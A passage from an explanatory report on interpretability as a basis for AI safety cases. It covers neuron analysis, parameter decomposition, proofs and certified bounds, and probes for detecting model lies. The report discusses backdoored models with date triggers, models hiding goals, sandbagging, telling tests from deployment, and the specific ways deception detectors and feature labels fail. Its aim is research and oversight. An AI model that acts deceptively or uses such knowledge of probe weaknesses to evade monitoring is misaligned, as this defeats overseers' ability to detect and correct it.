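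AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since telling a passage about Colorado from random text is much easier than telling it from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron (as a share of what any simulation could have undone). Descriptions worked best when a neuron was strongly active, which is when the model depends on it most.

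Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write rather than what activates them. The formula for an MLP block implies that each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, a column of W₂. Context can change the size and sign of the activation, but not the vector. In the cases they sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviours.

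A unit can have a fixed output without having a fixed role. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to describe, but an auditor also has to know when the neuron will be active to predict the model's behaviour, and its triggers have little in common except the name.

The neuron results are compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, each neuron could have a clear function even though the residual stream, through which neurons affect one another, is in superposition.

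### How many neurons a model uses at once

An MLP block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so neurons account for all of it. But an explanation has to be much shorter than the model, so an auditor would want to ignore most neurons on any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many can be ignored in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper.

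In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number used on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The last column below gives the number of possible pairs among those neurons.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Possible pairs |
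|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 98 million to 41 billion |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 480 million to 17 billion |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 1 billion to 5.5 billion |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 7 billion to 14 billion |

The study also found that the Goodfire result looks less sparse across the whole model. The original test left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The study has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire tested.

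Individual neurons may still be easy to understand, because a neuron can have one clear function whether 14,000 or 286,000 others are active with it. These counts are high partly because they cover the model's whole prediction, whereas one choice between "are" and "is" needed only about 200 neurons. But that smaller count applies only to a choice an auditor already thought to study. For behaviour nobody anticipated, the relevant count is the larger one, which grows with model size.

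### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, which are the same on every input. Braun and colleagues proposed it in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) summarises the aim as finding pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with the model needing as few of them as possible on any given input. Researchers call these pieces parameter components, but they are different from a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks, which are also called components.

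Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It works roughly as follows:

1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple subcomponents, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each subcomponent reads how far the incoming vector extends along v and writes that amount along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition.
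2. They train a second network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token.
3. They multiply each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anything in between.
4. They train the subcomponents and importances so that the output barely changes, whether they choose these numbers at random or search for the ones that do the most damage. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low.

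The search for damaging combinations is meant to rule out decompositions that contain one made-up piece for every training example and switch on only that piece when the example appears. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails when the output must stay correct whichever other pieces are also switched on, because those pieces ruin the answer. The same requirement discourages splitting one piece into several. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

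In the main decomposition, the model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token. The MLP blocks used fewer subcomponents than they have neurons, which Linsefors counts as evidence against superposition in neurons. In attention layers, most subcomponents spanned several heads, so a circuit that treats each head as a unit may split some mechanisms.

The researchers traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents could produce the answer with the others off. Some carried information that "princess" is female, and others responded to the verb. But when the search could partly switch the others back on, the probability of "her" fell from 90% to below 0.05%. A set that held up better had 150 subcomponents, and 95 of those also appeared at the same positions in the explanation for "The prince lost his". This overlap is a good sign for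 reuse, though the two prompts are nearly identical. The drop in probability also suggests that ordinary ablation can make circuits look much simpler than they are, because it doesn't test them with the rest of the model partly on.

Many subcomponents have short descriptions, and they scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features on a test of how coherent their uses are. But some did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The researchers also edited one by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, but they chose this edit because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

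The decomposition does less well on the third requirement. With every subcomponent on, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it matched the original after just 8% to 12% of training. GPT-4's autoencoder had a similar result while replacing only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison. The decomposition also broke down when the search for damaging combinations ran for longer, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust to such searches an explanation needs to be.

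The largest Gemma 3 model is about 400 times the size of the one decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In their forum announcement, the researchers describe the method as more or less ready for models that people care about. One commenter worried that it relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the most important circuits may be useful on many. The commenter guessed that circuits behind a model's attempts to avoid getting caught, for example, could be fairly rare in pretraining but much more active in later training. The researchers replied that the method had found subcomponents that the model uses on nearly every token, but it would struggle if many such circuits shared a layer.

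### When the interactions matter

The 41 billion pairs in the largest Gemma 3 model are a problem only if an auditor has to study them one by one. Two parts interact if removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

If two neurons simply add to the score of the next token, their interaction is zero and the auditor can study them separately. This is true of all the neurons in the last MLP block, if we ignore the rescaling step before the output. It can also be roughly true of parts in different layers. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, two subcomponents help to close an angle bracket. Removing one cut the probability of the right bracket from 54.7% to 15.8%, and removing the other cut it to 24.3%. If they contribute separately to the bracket's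 score, the two reductions in its odds should multiply when both are removed, leaving a probability of about 4.8%. The measured probability was 4.6%.

Pairs matter when two parts feed into a nonlinear function. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a and b are signals that are each either 0 or 1. The neuron activates only when both signals are 1, so studying either signal by itself would not reveal the effect. Attention also depends on pairs, because a head multiplies queries by keys. In the second layer of the small model, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents make 720 pairs, few enough for the researchers to calculate the strength of every one.

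Reading these interactions from the weights can overstate the problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that superposition can create large connections between parts that are never active together on real text. An auditor can ignore such connections for ordinary use, but they could matter on a strange prompt that activates both parts, such as one found by an attacker.

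Even when parts interact, a short rule may cover every pair. In long addition, digits interact through the carry, and the same rule works for any two numbers. But some interactions have to be learned case by case. If the code-writing models that Hubinger and colleagues trained had one neuron for the year 2024 and others for writing database queries, an auditor could describe each neuron correctly and see nothing wrong, because the harm comes from a connection between the year and the code.

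A compositional account therefore needs legible parts, since an auditor who can't say what the parts do has nothing to reason from, but legible parts aren't enough. The tests of neuron descriptions don't yet show whether anyone could predict what the neurons will do together, because they have a model predict how active one neuron will be on a given text. A test of composition would use the descriptions of earlier neurons to predict later ones, continue through to the output, and compare the predicted output with what the model does on new prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's answer.

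## What a safety case built on interpretability would have to show

A single finding, such as the trigger for the year 2024, is enough to show that a model has a dangerous mechanism, but a developer can't rely on one alone to argue that a model has none.

A method that works on only a quarter of prompts can still find a dangerous mechanism. If it finds nothing, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have found a mechanism that was there. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has one. If the search finds such mechanisms with probability s and never raises a false alarm, then after an unsuccessful search the chance is

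0.1(1 − s) / (1 − 0.1s).

If an audit has a 25% chance of detecting a flaw, finding none lowers the chance that the model has one only from 10% to 7.7%. With a 90% chance of detection, it falls to 1.1%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them, but accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Checking every feature

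The most ambitious way to show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism is to check all of its features. If researchers could list every feature, they could make claims about all of them at once, for example that none is part of a mechanism for deceiving users. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues raised it in 2022 in their work on superposition, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to it in 2023. It is appealing because a model has a finite number of features, even if what it can do with them is practically unlimited.

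Checking features one at a time would not be enough, because harmless parts can combine to do harm, as when a head that copies names copies a password. A case for absence therefore needs at least four premises:

1. The units are complete, so nothing that matters happens outside them.
2. The description of each unit is faithful to what the unit does.
3. The auditor knows the rule by which the units combine.
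4. All of this holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

The auditor also needs a definition of danger precise enough to apply to a mechanism, which nobody has for deception.

| Premise | If the model is not compositional | If the model is compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Complete units | Possible, but the list may be too long to read | Possible with a shorter list, but someone has to show that nothing is missing |
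| Faithful descriptions | Possible for the contexts studied, but a unit may do something else in the next one | Easier to test, but the tests still cover only a sample of contexts |
| Known rule | Fails, because no short rule exists | A short rule exists, but someone has to find it |
| Untested inputs | Fails without checking each case | Follows if the other three hold over the whole range of inputs |

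If the model is not compositional, the safety case fails at the combining rule. The first two premises could still hold, as they do for the lookup table of sums, but the auditor would have to read every entry, and a language model would have too many for anyone to finish.

If the model is compositional, the safety case becomes possible, but all four premises still need evidence. A model can be compositional even if the auditor has identified the wrong parts or the wrong rule for combining them. It could also follow a short set of rules almost everywhere but contain one exception for the year 2024.

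### How small gaps add up

Suppose an explanation traces an answer through 20 steps, and the description of each step is right on 98% of inputs. If errors at different steps are independent, the whole explanation is right on

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

of inputs. For the whole explanation to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. If all 20 descriptions fail on the same 2% of inputs, the whole explanation is right on the other 98%, but if each fails on a different 2%, it is right on only 60%. An auditor who doesn't know how the errors overlap can guarantee only the 60%. With 50 steps, the errors could cover every input, so the auditor could guarantee nothing. The explanation may do better in practice, because a model often has backup parts that make an error at one step harmless.

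An explanation of a model can miss rare dangerous behaviour even if it contains no errors. Suppose it correctly explains 99.9% of the model's use, and the model does something dangerous on one input in a million. The unexplained 0.1% is a thousand times larger than the dangerous share, so the dangerous inputs could all fall within it. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

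Behavioural testing has trouble with rare behaviour too. A tester would need about three million random inputs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. This works only if the test inputs resemble those in real use, and a trigger such as a future date would never come up in testing. Measuring coverage by frequency, as in the earlier calculation about lists of circuits, is therefore a poor way to judge how much of the risk has been covered.

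### Proofs that use an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP blocks.

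The model has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run it on all of them. Doing so proves the model's accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But each additional number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64, so the approach soon becomes impossible.

The researchers found that all the models work the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38.

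Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each combines a calculation, run on one model's weights, with a general argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The proofs assume that the unexplained parts of the model do whatever would hurt accuracy most, instead of ablating those parts.

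| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's three paths and check each fully | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head attends | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The shortest proofs, which simplify two of the paths further | 2 million | 28.3% |

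The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy is about four million times shorter than one that runs every input. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Because of the way attention mixes its inputs, a model that gets the relevant simple sequences right must also get sequences that combine them right.

A little understanding raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% for roughly the same amount of computation. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). The crude way is to find the lowest value of each term separately, but f may be lowest when y is 3 and g when y is 50, and y can't be both. If the researcher knows that g depends mostly on y and hardly on z, they can move most of g into the first term, where y has only one value at a time.

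Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations. This is attractive because ordinary faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. The head's attention depends on a product of four matrices, and a very simple approximation of that product is accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors in the real model don't combine this way, but the researchers had no short way to prove it. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and suspect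 that there is often no short explanation of why they stay small. One response they suggest is to argue about typical errors instead of the worst case, which would give up some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

Even the 95.3% guarantee is far from what a safety case needs. It allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000. If an input that produced one of those wrong answers were a dangerous trigger, the proof would not reveal it. The method works for any property that someone can define formally, but "returns the largest number" is much easier to define than "does not deceive the user".

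Later work has extended the approach to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. Its new explanation gave tighter accuracy guarantees from shorter proofs, and for many networks the guarantee was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) added a formal proof about an MLP layer that earlier explanations of the same kind of model had left as a black box.

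All these proofs required people to write an argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error from the previous one, as in the earlier calculation for a chain of parts, and also adds new error, partly because the method treats features separately even when several affect the same neuron.

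In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for only 30% of the total input from features. Extra training of the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method still gives useful guarantees only within single MLP layers, not for the whole model. This is partly because the features in these dictionaries interact too much to be treated separately, which is direct evidence about how features combine.

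### Guarantees for a limited range of inputs

Even if nobody can prove that a model is safe on every input, researchers can try to prove something about a limited set. Such a guarantee covers every input in the set, including untested ones, but none outside it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to image networks, finding circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs, or when the activations outside the circuit vary within set limits.

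*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tested two of the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled duplicate-token heads. One head attended to the expected word on all 60 prompts and the other on 36. The researchers then tried to prove that the word receiving the most attention would stay the same if every number in the prompt's starting vectors could change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for the first head but on only one for the second, so the pair passed together on one prompt. Two other heads in the same layer passed together on all 60.

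This shows that two heads with the same label can differ in ways that ordinary inspection misses. It doesn't refute the original circuit, because Wang and colleagues never claimed that it would hold under such changes.

The ranges in these proofs are also very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The range that certified the first head on every prompt is smaller still, so it contains no other sentence, even one that differs by a single word. The method is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per input on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. It certified 41% of cases on that model, although a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might be true. Beyond the first layer, the guarantees depend partly on sampled estimates with a safety margin.

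An auditor would care more about changes of wording. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. The model's most active features relate to that subject, so an auditor reading them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the same auditor would allow the request.

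The researchers tested this with autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each edit, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.37 to 0.79 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.13 to 0.54 when another model rephrased the whole sentence. The autoencoders and transcoders do not explain all of the change, because the one-word edits also altered the underlying model's next-token prediction 21% of the time in the one model where the researchers checked.

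Ladner and Althoff then calculated a bound on how far an autoencoder's output could be from the real activations for any combination of synonyms. Training the autoencoder for this worst case cut the bound by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, they could guarantee that a feature would stay on the top-20 list for only two or three of the 20. They also point out that a faithful autoencoder can be incomplete, because a dictionary with too few features may never represent the unsafe one.

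Their plan for whole models is compositional. They would check each layer over a range of inputs, then show that everything one layer can produce falls inside the range they checked for the next. Long addition works this way, since every column can handle either possible carry. For GPT-2, the checked ranges don't yet cover everything the previous layers can produce. At one layer, the range they could check was about five times too small.

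Bounded guarantees will probably be most useful where the developer controls the inputs, for example in a system that reads forms with fixed fields. Auditors cannot rely on such limits on the inputs to an open chat window or an agent that browses the web.

### What developers rely on now

Developers already publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and these arguments depend very little on interpretability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026 and uses widely within the company. To judge how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, Anthropic uses behavioural audits, monitoring of training data, experience with earlier models and tests of whether the model can keep secrets. To judge how likely an attempt is to succeed, it relies on monitoring and security. It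 concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

In discussing earlier models, Anthropic mainly argues that they could not have hidden a harmful goal for long across so much use without somebody seeing warning signs. It writes that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work. That work adds some confidence to the argument but doesn't have to establish that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

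Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The claim that comes closest to ruling out misalignment is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the details of training and an alignment assessment. Anthropic argues separately that misalignment appearing only in some contexts has low expected harm. This second claim faces the rare-trigger problem, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

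Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access to information than Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers write that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A review on these terms can test the report's reasoning but not much of the evidence behind it.

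Anthropic's case depends partly on what its models cannot yet do. The first of the eight claims is that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and such an argument gets weaker with each new model. In assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than usual. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Once a model is capable enough to hide a harmful goal, developers will need better evidence that it doesn't have one. Interpretability could supply that evidence only if it gets much better at supporting claims that something is absent from a model.

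Aircraft and nuclear safety specialists might object to relying so heavily on searching a finished model for problems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risk at every stage of design, and not just because the planes didn't crash in tests.

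An interpretability audit at the end of training would be open to the same criticism, however thorough it was. Anthropic's reports partly address this criticism because they cover training as well as the finished model. For example, Anthropic checks training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. But it acknowledges that its checks missed some flawed tasks until the model had trained on them.

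### Whether evidence from internals would persuade anyone

A correct interpretability finding may change nothing if decision-makers don't believe it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this is likely when the evidence comes only from a model's internals. Suppose a well-tested method indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, but nobody can see why, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw a valuable model. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that activates at suspicious moments. To justify expensive measures, the evidence has to be traceable to behaviour that many people can recognise as bad.

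On this view, interpretability is best used to find such behaviour, for example by identifying an input on which the model does something plainly harmful. Redwood Research warns that a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also help people decide whether an act of sabotage was deliberate, and a company's own staff could take precautions based on it without having to convince anyone else.

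One reply is that internal and behavioural evidence can support each other. Redwood Research accepts that a reading of a model's reasoning could be convincing if the reasoning looked malicious and the reading also predicted what the model did next. Another reply is that people can check a formal proof without trusting an interpretability researcher, because anyone can rerun the calculation. This works only for properties that someone can state formally, so for now it can help verify that a model finds the largest of four numbers, but not that it isn't deceptive.

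Evidence that a model is safe is in some ways harder to make persuasive than evidence that it is dangerous. An auditor who finds a trigger can demonstrate it to a sceptic, but one who finds nothing has no behaviour to show. The best substitute is a record of finding flaws planted in models, though sceptics can reply that those flaws were easier to find than real ones. However, a company may accept evidence that lets it release a model more readily than evidence that forces it to withdraw one. Evidence from a model's internals might then persuade people too easily, which is a good reason for outsiders to check it.

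### Whether deployment has to wait

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that authorities should not make mechanistic understanding the deciding condition for using AI. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper proposes a similar system for AI, in which authorities would approve a particular use instead of a model in general. Each use would need a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal and conditions for withdrawal, and missing any one of these would block approval.

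This standard is sensible for many uses, but current practice often falls short of it. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 9% of the devices had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release. A narrow domain also helps interpretability, because an auditor has fewer inputs to cover.

The strongest objection is that interpretability may be the only way to detect a deceptive goal. A hospital can act on a surgeon's mistakes because they show up in patients' outcomes. But a model with a hidden goal might pass every check until it had a good opportunity to pursue that goal, and by then withdrawing approval might be too late. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models can often tell tests from real use and can underperform on purpose.

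They accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to find such goals, but reply that understanding a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. In one medical study, a model's internal representations revealed hazards 53 percentage points more reliably than its answers did, but the researchers could not use those representations to correct the answers. This shows that internal evidence is not sufficient, but it doesn't answer the objection that such evidence may be necessary. The gap also means that someone who checked only the answers would have missed hazards that the model had represented.

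The proposal is more convincing for some uses of a model than for others. A model that helps radiologists read scans has a narrow job, and doctors can compare its answers with later diagnoses. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview for research, security and training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. Nobody can list in advance all the situations it will encounter in this work, and some kinds of sabotage, such as putting a subtle flaw in a later model's training data, might not show up in any outcome that people monitor.

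## Detecting deception without a full account of the model

An auditor who can't show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism may still be able to tell when it is lying. A model with a hidden goal would probably have to lie about it eventually, and an auditor with a reliable lie detector could ask about the model's goals and check whether the answer was honest. The detector would need only some internal sign that accompanies lies and is absent from honest answers, not an explanation of the whole model.

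### What deception might consist of

Whether such a sign exists depends on how models deceive. Deception could be a reusable primitive that operates whenever a model misleads anyone. It could also be several separate mechanisms, such as one for flattering users and another for concealing a crime. Or a model might deceive using only ordinary parts, such as those that recall the truth, track what the listener believes and choose the next word. Training a detector on some lies and testing it on others should give different results in each case.

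| If deception is | A detector trained on some lies | Changing the parts it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One primitive | Works on all other lies | Reduces every kind of lying |
| A family of mechanisms | Works on similar lies and fails on the rest | Reduces one kind of lying |
| A use of ordinary parts | Works where lies share a topic, wording or situation, and flags honest answers that share them too | Also disrupts honest behaviour |

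A transfer test can't settle the question by itself. An activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so many directions can separate a small set of lies from a small set of honest answers. A detector may use one that works only for those examples, even if a more general direction exists.

Even when a detector works on new subjects, it may not be detecting deception. In *Rift* (2026), a detector trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. But there were only 12 facts per subject and all the lies followed the same template, so the detector may have learned to recognise the template.

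### How well probes transfer

Most of these detectors are linear probes. A linear probe computes a score w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is a direction learned from examples, and flags an answer if its score passes a threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known probe design, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on. Researchers give the model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe might get only "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false. Any difference between the two versions must then come from the instruction, which should make the probe a detector of the intention to deceive.

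The probe transferred well to situations very different from its training data, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading. Its AUROC was above 0.96. This is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

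Natarajan and colleagues tested the design on ten datasets of lies by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The original probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. They then wrote new pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721, and using the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to deny facts they know, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

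These results favour a family of mechanisms over one primitive, but the figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each match after seeing how all the probes did, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matched probes often still do better when the type of deception is known in advance, but an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour wouldn't know the type.

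Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. But they were barely better than guessing (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the probes with narrower training sets did not pick up.

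They also showed that two probes can look unrelated and still detect the same thing. Researchers usually compare probes by the angle between their directions, which treats every dimension as equally important. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions but varied along the equivalent of fewer than 100. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

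similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

Suppose the activations have three dimensions but vary only along the first. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. But both rank the activations in the same order, and their weighted similarity is 1. Weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for cosine similarity.

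Researchers may be able to read a direction that the model does not use. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the specific directions, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore be a by-product of several mechanisms rather than a primitive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

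### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The hardest test so far is Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the benchmark's datasets differ in what the lie is about and why the model tells it. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, far worse than guessing.

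In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for detecting deception. On three of the four models, this direction transferred across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on the hazardous questions it was mostly detecting the words of a denial. Nearly all the lies there were denials, so flagging every reply that denies knowledge achieves an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. On replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the main directions of this type did no better on Llama than random ones.

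They then built a direction for knowledge itself. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same denial, and subtracted one average activation from the other. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, did so by a small margin on a third, and failed on the fourth.

The evidence is therefore consistent with this kind of lie being a combination of ordinary parts. The model has the relevant information and outputs a denial of it. Each of these routinely happens without deception, so a detector has to detect the combination. Al Zami and colleagues tried this by adding the two scores. The sum ranked lies better than an ordinary probe at the same depth on all four models, though on Llama it was no better on average than the direction from role-play alone. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers,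 none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

### Features with "deception" in their labels

If deception were a primitive, we might expect a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features that were already labelled as related to deception. They put models into a party game at the point where the secret leader of one team must say which team it is on and can win by lying. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

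The researchers checked features of a small Gemma model with labels such as "deception and betrayal". Most stayed inactive when the model lied, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, but the model kept lying. When they used the same method to suppress banana features, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

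The labels may be the main problem. A feature labelled "deception" may represent the topic of deception, which a model needs to follow a novel about betrayal, and stay inactive when the model itself deceives. DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so the pattern may reflect trading rather than deception.

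Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes built on autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes, a simpler method.

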